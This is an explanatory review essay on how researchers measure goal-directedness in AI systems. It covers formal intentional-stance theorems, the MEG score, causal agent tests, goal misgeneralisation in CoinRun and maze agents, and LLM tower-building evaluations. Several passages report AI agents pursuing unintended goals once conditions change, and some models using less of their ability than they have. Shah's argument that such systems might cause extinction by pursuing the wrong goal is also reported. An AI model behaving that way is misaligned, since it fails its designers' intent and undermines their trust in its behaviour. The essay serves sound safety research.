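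More observation would not solve this problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* imagines a theorist who knows a system's whole *policy*, which specifies how likely the system is to take each action after any sequence of inputs. She then attributes to it a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions, supplies the system's inputs, and may produce a success signal at any step, which the system never sees. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of producing at least one success in that environment. A teleo-environment therefore represents both a goal and a set of beliefs, and the beliefs need not match the system's real surroundings.

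Every system has at least one permissible attribution. For instance, every policy is optimal if success is certain whatever the system does. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one. The paper reports a theorem that a policy can meet this requirement if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. A policy that does choose at random is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well, so it can't be the only optimal one. If the policy is deterministic, the theorist can invent an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

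The first paper calls the theorem a "no-go theorem" in a sense, and presents it as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The theorem rules out one simple test, checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal, because every system would pass. The calculation for the triangle instead tests whether a limited set of goals predicted the path better than a set of rules did. But the theorem shows how much that calculation depends on the goals and rules listed and the weights given to them.

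A second result concerns how the attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds it enters room X, otherwise it enters room Y, and it can't tell the rooms apart. Only action A brings success in X, and only action B brings success in Y. The system should do B, as if it were sure it was in Y, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An ordinary observer would think X more likely. The paper calls this way of updating beliefs *value-laden filtering*, because it takes account of what the system senses and also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. Someone who inferred the system's beliefs from its action without considering its goal would think it had misjudged where it was. Such updating is always permissible for a system with no limits on its memory or reasoning,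 but not for every system with limits.

The paper acknowledges that its framework provides no way to tell which permissible attribution is better or more natural. Researchers who want to measure goal-directedness therefore have to add a restriction, and they have tried several.

One solution is to penalise complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each utility function a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of bits needed to write it down. The function that lists the dot's 20 moves takes at least 20 bits, so its weight is at most about one in a million. It predicts the moves with certainty, while a coin-toss hypothesis gives them a probability of about one in a million, so the penalty cancels the function's advantage. "Heads for cell 4" needs only about three bits to specify one of the seven cells, and it can keep predicting moves indefinitely.

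The same penalty has to apply to devices. A device can contain a program that plans how to reach a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device by adding a planner of fixed length to the description. However long the observer watches, the agent description's advantage can't exceed the penalty for that added length. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well. But their agents' planning would carry no such penalty, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in.

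### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A different restriction is to define the utility function over outcomes and leave out the system's own actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is pursuing a given utility function than by guessing at random.

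The measure needs a prediction of how an imperfect pursuer would behave. For each level of success that a policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. "Entropy" is a measure of randomness, and choosing the maximum avoids building in any assumption beyond the level of success. When there is a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). The number β represents how reliably it pursues the goal. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The score is then:

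MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and *m* ranges over the model policies just described. The sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the action the system takes, *s* is the information it has, and *n* is the number of actions available. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model policy does the same, and the average log-probability it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling or reversing every utility doesn't change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the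 cheese therefore also scores 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect.

When the system's goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score achieved by any utility function in a class. If the possible goals concern a single fact, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three functions need checking: one that favours getting it, one that favours not getting it and one that is indifferent.

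MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. So if the fox's digging affects its survival only through what it catches, survival can never score higher than the catch as the fox's goal.

They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid in which a simulated agent has to get from one top corner to the other. The top row between the corners is a cliff, and wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square towards it. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. In the first experiment, as the share of actions the policy took at random rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to almost zero, and the highest score found by searching over many utility functions fell from 26.1 to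 0.09.

In the second experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Best score found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell as the task became easier, because more policies would have done well by chance. The best score found by searching over utility functions stayed high. When the goal region was larger, the agent still went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its moves better than the true reward did, even though the agent was optimal for the true reward. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the true reward's. The search uses a neural network and may miss the best function, so its result is only a lower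 bound on the best possible score.

MEG compares a goal with random choice rather than with a device, so it can give a different result for the dot in the corridor. If a dot that always moves right starts only in cells 1 to 3, it takes the best route to cell 4 every time and gets the maximum score for reaching it. The agent/device calculation would have left the odds between the two simple hypotheses even. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this kind of problem and say that a score applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. They also warn that the choice of outcomes can mislead, because a low score may mean only that nobody measured the relevant one. Every deterministic policy can get the maximum score if the outcomes measured are its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

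### If actions had different effects

An observer can distinguish "always moves right" from "heads for cell 4" by starting the dot on the other side of cell 4. This test can't separate "heads for cell 4" from the rule "right in cells 1 to 3, left in cells 5 to 7", because both predict the same move everywhere. The observer could prefer the goal because it is simpler, or change what the dot's actions do.

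*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this second idea to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its prices to make a profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

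Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7, while going left gets it with a probability of 0.3. The experimenter then makes the cheese likely to be on the left instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. After enough trials to learn about the change, a mouse that was going right to get cheese should go left. If it keeps going right, it was not choosing that side to get cheese. They give an algorithm that uses such experiments to work out which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve.

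The test is close to Taylor's idea that an animal with a goal acts because the action would work. In the corridor, the observer could reverse the dot's controls so that its signal for "right" moves it left. A dot that can learn and has the goal of reaching cell 4 will start sending the opposite signals, while a dot that follows the fixed rule will keep sending the old ones and move away from cell 4.

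The test has awkward results for systems that can't learn. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a policy. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy is fixed and usually doesn't adapt. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This may not help an observer who wants to know about the finished policy, because a policy that skilfully pursues a goal in thousands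 of situations can fail the test, as the rock does.

Kenton and colleagues make two objections to the agent/device calculation. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten. The calculation also uses only the system's behaviour, so it may count an accidentally perfect system, like the rock, as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal test requires a researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms" by hand, and that the same situation can pass or fail depending on the labels. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that the causal test has the advantage of going beyond the conditions already observed, and suggest that applying their measure to altered environments might provide the same advantage.

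### Goals drawn at random

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure intended to be easier to compute for large systems. It is based on how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly drawn reward than from choosing actions at random.

Xu and Rivera use three ways of generating policies. The first picks a policy uniformly at random. The second gives every state or move a random reward and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The third does the same but gives a significant reward to only a few states or moves. They treat such sparse rewards as simple goals, and expect them to favour policies that look further ahead. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods.

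Suppose the dot in the corridor may also stay where it is. There are then 3⁷, or 2,187, rules that give a move for each cell. Someone who picks a rule at random has a 1 in 2,187 chance of getting "go to cell 4 and stay there". If she instead picks a cell at random, rewards the dot for being there and finds the best rule, her chance is 1 in 7, about 312 times as high.

Nobody can count a large system's policies this way, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives the more goal-directed method a probability of *c*, the ratio is *c* / (1 − *c*). A probability of 80 per cent gives a score of 4.

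They first tried this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four possible actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy kept the system in the same state. Policies with higher scores did this less and could reach more states, an ability that earlier work had linked with seeking power. In less orderly random environments, the policies optimal for random rewards were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier had little to detect.

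A test with a simulated taxi was less successful. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals, which Xu and Rivera count as evidence against their method. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. One version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on these models' internal activity then correctly ordered models tuned on a different set of problems by how sparse their training was. This is good evidence that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but weak evidence about goals, because no independent evidence showed that the sparsely trained models were pursuing anything to a greater degree.

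*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) builds on these ideas by combining tests of behaviour with a search for information about goals inside a model. It warns that success alone becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems improve. Other researchers have moved from formulas to graded scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The test rates an AI system on five dimensions, including whether it keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Regulators could use its levels as thresholds for managing risk.

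### What a score measures

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, argues that all such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. The argument relies partly on cases where the measures seem to go wrong.

In one case, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so its wandering can't be distinguished from looking for cheese. In another case, the grid contains a black hole instead of cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one formalises the situation.

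MEG handles both cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If every policy achieves the same utility, the only model policy is random choice, and the score is zero by definition. Rajcic and Søgaard object that with no cheese, zero is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret a score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a grid without cheese provides none. Evidence that a mouse is looking for cheese would have to come from its behaviour elsewhere. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that later work by Tom Everitt and colleagues could in theory deal with such cases. That work first estimates what a system can do, then measures how fully the system uses those abilities for a task.

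Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the detail of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just something to eat, much as the rat might have wanted its particular pellets or sweetness in general. An observer can test some of these descriptions, but she can always think of another condition that she has not tested. CliffWorld provides an example that Rajcic and Søgaard do not use. The researchers had chosen the reward and knew that the policy was optimal for it, yet a narrower goal scored nearly twice as high when the region had four squares. Starting the agent nearer to the neglected squares might reverse this result, but the original score did not show that such a test was needed.

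They also consider two mice, each of which decides where to go partly by predicting the other. The calculations quickly become too large to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, since AI systems interact with people and with one another, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that the lack of a measurement isn't evidence that something is absent.

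They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because different inner states can serve the same goal. To demonstrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used a second classifier to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The predictions were no better than chance. They acknowledge that the second classifier's design may explain this result, though a linear and a non-linear version both failed. The experiment also differs from the usual attempts to find goals inside a system. Sorting points into classes is hardly a goal in the sense of an outcome that a system acts to bring about, and researchers more often examine a network's activity while it works than its raw weights.

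The central claim is that a score describes a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. This is correct, because the agent/device calculation needs a list of goals and a list of rules, and MEG needs a choice of outcomes. For example, if an experimenter steers the yellow triangle straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation will classify it as an agent, although the only goal involved may be the experimenter's.

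But a relation can be a matter of fact. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame can still find that one of them measured a car's speed wrongly. Similarly, two observers who agree on the two hypotheses for the dot, the priors and the noise must both arrive at 0.9 after it moves left from cell 6. The result could have been 0.1 if the dot had gone the other way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a related reply: a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit because its definition includes the objectives it is relative to. It adds that the measure can show that some objective fits the behaviour well, but not that a particular objective is the system's own.

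The comparison with speed is limited because physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, but no similar rule converts scores between different lists of goals. An observer can still check whether her conclusion holds when she makes reasonable changes to her list. If a robot appears to be heading for its dock under every list she tries, the choice of list matters little. If adding one plausible rule removes that appearance, her conclusion depended more on her list than on the robot. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this. They say they don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

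Their own proposal is to watch how behaviour develops in simulations of many interacting agents, looking for features such as persistence without assuming any mental states. This avoids assuming that a goal is written inside the system, but the person watching still has to choose which outcome to look for, because a system persists only with respect to some outcome.

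## The game-playing agent and the coin: training behaviour that fits several goals

A dot that moves right from cells 1, 2 and 3 may be heading for cell 4 or may always move right, and an observer can't tell which until the dot starts from the far side of cell 4. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the same ambiguity in neural networks that had learned to play video games. Their best-known example is CoinRun, where a figure starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

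### The coin moves

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It earned 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the level, and no points for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Once the agent could reliably get there, the researchers moved the coin to random places and let the agent play without further training. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

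Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability instead. Their formal definition uses the comparison between agents and devices. The system must earn little reward, and a set of goals must predict its path better than a set of rules does.

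An agent that runs to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, testing their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a crude program that moved right, up and right, or down and right at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin lay behind the agent as it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall.

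"Reach the end" is itself ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

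### Why training could not separate the goals

In the training levels, getting the coin always meant reaching the end. A second programmer might want an agent that runs to the end of the level, and award the 10 points for arriving at the spot beside the wall. Her code would differ from the first programmer's but award the same points at the same moments. With the same levels and the same random numbers, her training would produce the same network. The goal is therefore underdetermined for the learning algorithm as well as for an observer.

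*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this kind of ambiguity formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies under all training conditions. The ambiguity can remain even if an engineer labels every training example correctly. The system may learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give, and these differ only when the engineer makes a mistake.

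Something besides the rewards must make an agent more likely to learn one goal than another. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that depend on simpler features or that are met more often. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys had helped it open chests during training, but it kept collecting them after it had enough to open every chest.

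The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the goals require different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went to it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to get the agent to collect coins anywhere.

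A few such levels are not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why, using a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the mouse's score in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training doesn't always find the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score, it may produce this mouse. In their experiments, ordinary training produced a mouse that ignored the cheese unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had it away from the corner. When the false goal was a dish instead of the corner, 1 per cent was enough.

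Their alternative is to train on the mazes where the mouse has the most *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score. A mouse that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it is not, so the training keeps selecting the second kind of maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimises the worst regret must also do nearly as well as possible in any mix of mazes from the same range. In the corner maze, all their versions of this method worked even when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1 per cent of mazes. In the game with keys and chests, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. The method also needs a reliable reward in the mazes where the goals lead to different behaviour, so it can't help designers who never work out what they want there.

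### Predicting a goal from the training that produced it

If rewards alone don't determine the goal, it might still be possible to predict it from a fuller record of the training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that learned to find a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, which it had not been trained to choose between, and recorded which one it reached first. The tests covered 276 pairs of objects.

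The choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If the difference is 2, for example, the agent should choose A 88 per cent of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

Training also affected the scores in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the agent still favoured features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value that feature more and the second object's new feature less. For example, an agent that already seeks crosses can find a black cross without learning much about black.

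Brown and Young built a model of this process with ten numbers for each agent, one for each colour and shape. Simulated training raises the numbers for the current goal's features until the agent would reliably go to that goal, and the second stage starts with the numbers from the end of the first. They fitted the model's settings to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. But every agent used the same kind of network and learning algorithm, and the researchers ran each agent's training only once. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, even though order sometimes changed an agent's preferences significantly.

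Such predictions may not carry over to different agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it favoured colour over shape. Both groups used image-processing networks and the same family of learning algorithm, yet their agents had opposite preferences.

### Learning from later effects

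Butlin uses training history to answer a different question, whether a system has goals at all. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Dretske held that an output counts as an action if:

1. an internal state of the system is correlated with some feature of its environment;
2. the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state; and
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

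A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Seeing a red pellet puts its visual system into a certain state, and the bird learns to peck when in that state because the state reliably indicates good food.

Butlin objects that the theory also counts AlexNet as an agent. AlexNet is a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. It learned by *supervised learning*, in which the system produces an answer and then receives the correct one. Pictures of pandas came to cause a particular pattern of activity in the network, and it learned to answer "panda" when the pattern occurred because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet meets all three of the theory's conditions, but Butlin thinks it doesn't pursue a goal any more than a heart does.

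What AlexNet lacks, in his view, is a way to learn from the later effects of its outputs. Its label for one picture has no influence on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the system faces next, and some actions are worth taking only for that reason. Butlin's example is Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation and corrects the estimate by a fraction of:

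R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward and Q(s, a) is the current estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*. Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose a game figure has to jump over a pit and then step onto a coin worth 10 points. After some practice, the estimate for the step is 10. The jump itself earns nothing, and the estimate for it is still 0. If γ is 0.9, the correction is based on 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the jump rises. The figure learns to jump because jumping takes it to a place where it can earn points.

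Butlin concludes that an entity is an agent, and so has goals, if and only if it learned to produce some of its outputs through a process sensitive to these later effects. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not generally an agent, because pulling a lever doesn't change the machines it faces next. A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied isn't one either, because it hasn't learned. The CoinRun agent qualifies, even after its training stops, because Butlin's condition concerns how it came to act as it does.

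Engineers could record what the CoinRun agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. A perfect copy would run past the same coins, but Butlin says it would not be an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the effects of its moves. This is hard to accept, since no test of the finished networks' behaviour could reveal the difference. His view explains why each network came to behave as it does, but it doesn't help predict what either will do next.

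It also doesn't clearly settle which goal the original has. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward. In the first programmer's game, the coin produced the reward and the wall happened to be beside it. Her agent's moves were arguably selected for getting the coin, so it makes a mistake when it runs past one. The second programmer's agent has the same network, but when it runs past a coin it would be doing what its moves were selected for. Butlin could accept this, as he accepts that a chance replica of a person would not at first be an agent. But two identical networks will behave identically whatever goals their histories give them.

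Bennett's approach to the animal that snaps at flies and bark suggests instead that an agent isn't after coins if it passes them up everywhere except at the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants, although people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. The reward in training provides a standard for judging an agent's behaviour, but that behaviour may not be organised around meeting the standard.

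### A language model trained both ways

Many language models learn first by predicting text and then by reinforcement learning. Butlin argues that the first stage cannot produce an agent, because the model's predictions during training don't affect what it reads next. He mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with reinforcement learning to respond well to people, but does not separately assess whether it is an agent.

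In a simple test case from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used supervised learning to teach a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Each question appeared once with the label A and once with the label B. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The model began its replies as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

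The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, the model behaved like Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on questions labelled A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on the same questions labelled B. When trained on label B instead, the model behaved like Bob. Barzdukas and colleagues conclude that reinforcement had selected between two policies that supervised learning had already built.

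Whether this made the model an agent in Butlin's sense depends on what counts as an output. If each reply is a single output, the model is much like the program with the slot machines, since its reply to one question doesn't affect the next. But a language model produces a reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Naming itself Alice brought no reward in itself but made a correct answer more likely to follow, just as the jump over the pit led to the coin. If each piece counts as an output, the model learned to call itself Alice for the sake of a later effect. Reinforcement would then have taught it to choose the name, though much of its ability to answer questions came from earlier training.

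Reinforcement still didn't settle what the goal was. "Answer questions correctly" and "answer questions labelled A correctly" fit the rewarded behaviour equally well. Behaviour on questions labelled B distinguished the two, as behaviour with the moved coin had in CoinRun. The researchers had deliberately built in the narrower alternative, and they warn that their construction may not closely resemble failures that arise naturally.

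### Functions from designers and users

Designers usually know what they want a system to do, so their intentions might give its parts a function even when its training history does not. A clockmaker can say what each wheel is for because she put it there for a reason, but nobody placed the individual connections in a neural network this way. The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks lack functions derived from their designers' intentions, because the designers don't have the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

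A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies that designers can give a part a function without knowing that it exists. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals help it do so. On this account, a system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A part's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

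The reply is convincing about parts, and it lets an engineer say that a part has malfunctioned without knowing how the network was trained. But a deployment function can change while the network stays the same. A studio might use the CoinRun agent to collect coins, or to check that each new level has a passable route to the end. A part that detects the end wall would contribute to the second job, but to the first only when the coin is at the wall. Neither use would change where the agent runs. Similarly, a farmer may keep a dog to guard sheep, and the dog may stay with them only because it gets fed there.

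### Predicting behaviour nobody has seen

The CoinRun agent is an awkward case for the intentional stance. Under Dennett's rules, an observer works out what a system ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Anyone who had watched the training levels and knew how the game awarded points would have said that the agent wanted the coin, and every prediction based on that would have been correct until the coin was moved.

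Rohin Shah, a researcher who also worked on *Goal Misgeneralization*, raised a general version of this problem in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. In arguments that AI could cause human extinction, a system does something in new circumstances that it has never done before, usually because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Shah asks why, if having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, those predictions should still hold in circumstances unlike any people have observed. He thinks that these arguments need further support, such as details of the mechanism, trends in past systems or knowledge of what training tends to produce.

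Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, adds that the stance is useful only to someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about one another, and to some extent about foxes, but know much less about a neural network with a trillion parameters. Even if goals are usually simple, that doesn't narrow the options enough, because "get the coin" and "move right" are both simple, and the agent followed "move right", which its designers hadn't intended.

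jbkjr, who wrote *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, gave a better reply. An observer can require her account of a system's goals both to fit the behaviour she has already seen and to predict behaviour in new conditions. To build such an account, she needs assumptions about the system's structure and the biases of its training. These assumptions supplement the intentional stance without replacing it, because they explain why describing the system in terms of goals should keep working. Shah agreed with this.

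On this reply, the stance is not enough by itself, but it is useful because describing the CoinRun agent as after either the coin or the end of the level shows an observer which test to run. Armstrong and colleagues developed a method along these lines. Their company's proprietary algorithm took screens from the new levels, without reward information, and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to the coin and the right-hand end. A person then chose between them by picking one of two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels and turned back for coins it had passed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice in the new kind of level, which the original agent never had.

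Other evidence can make some goals seem more likely than others before anyone runs a test. Brown and Young's model does this for agents in mazes. For language models, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examined how training a model to follow one value affects its tendency to follow others. Researchers could predict these effects better from the model's internal activity while it applied values to particular situations than from written descriptions of the values.

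In each of these studies, the researchers could check their predictions by putting the system in the new situation. Nobody could safely do this for the situations that concern Shah. A prediction about them would have to rely on kinds of evidence that had worked in milder cases. It would also have to assume that the system would not treat the dangerous case differently, and the language model did treat the same question differently when the label changed.

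## A language-model agent sent to a target: testing goals by behaviour and by internal states

The CoinRun agent was good at getting past obstacles but usually ignored the coin, so its failure was evidence about its goal. Many failures are not evidence of this kind, since a driver who gets lost on the way to the airport may want to catch her flight as much as anyone at the gate. When an AI agent misses its target, it may have been pursuing a different goal, but it may also have lacked the ability to reach the target or had the wrong information about where things were.

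Two groups of researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart in language models. One measured how fully a model used its abilities. The other looked for a map of the surroundings in a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's mistakes made sense given that map.

### How much of its ability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as follows:

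GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance the model's abilities allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could average 16.8 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but averages 16.2 cm, it scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A second model that also averages 16.2 cm, but can't measure any more accurately, scores 1.

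To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues give it each part of the task separately. In the tower task, each measurement of a block is noisy, but the model can take as many as it likes. They first ask the model only to work out the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size on every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. The simulated builder's average is the "best performance" in the formula.

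In a second task, the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task adds the noisy measurements to all this. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks.

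Most of the models performed below their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to performing at their full ability, and may have done so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but didn't, and built a poor pair of towers.

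These scores differ from ordinary measures of success. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on it because they built as accurately as when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly in isolation but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In another test, a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild followed the same order, except among the Gemini models.

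A long conversation can make a language model less accurate, so the drop might not reflect a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the same steps themselves. Encouragement made a smaller difference. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below the estimate of what it could build.

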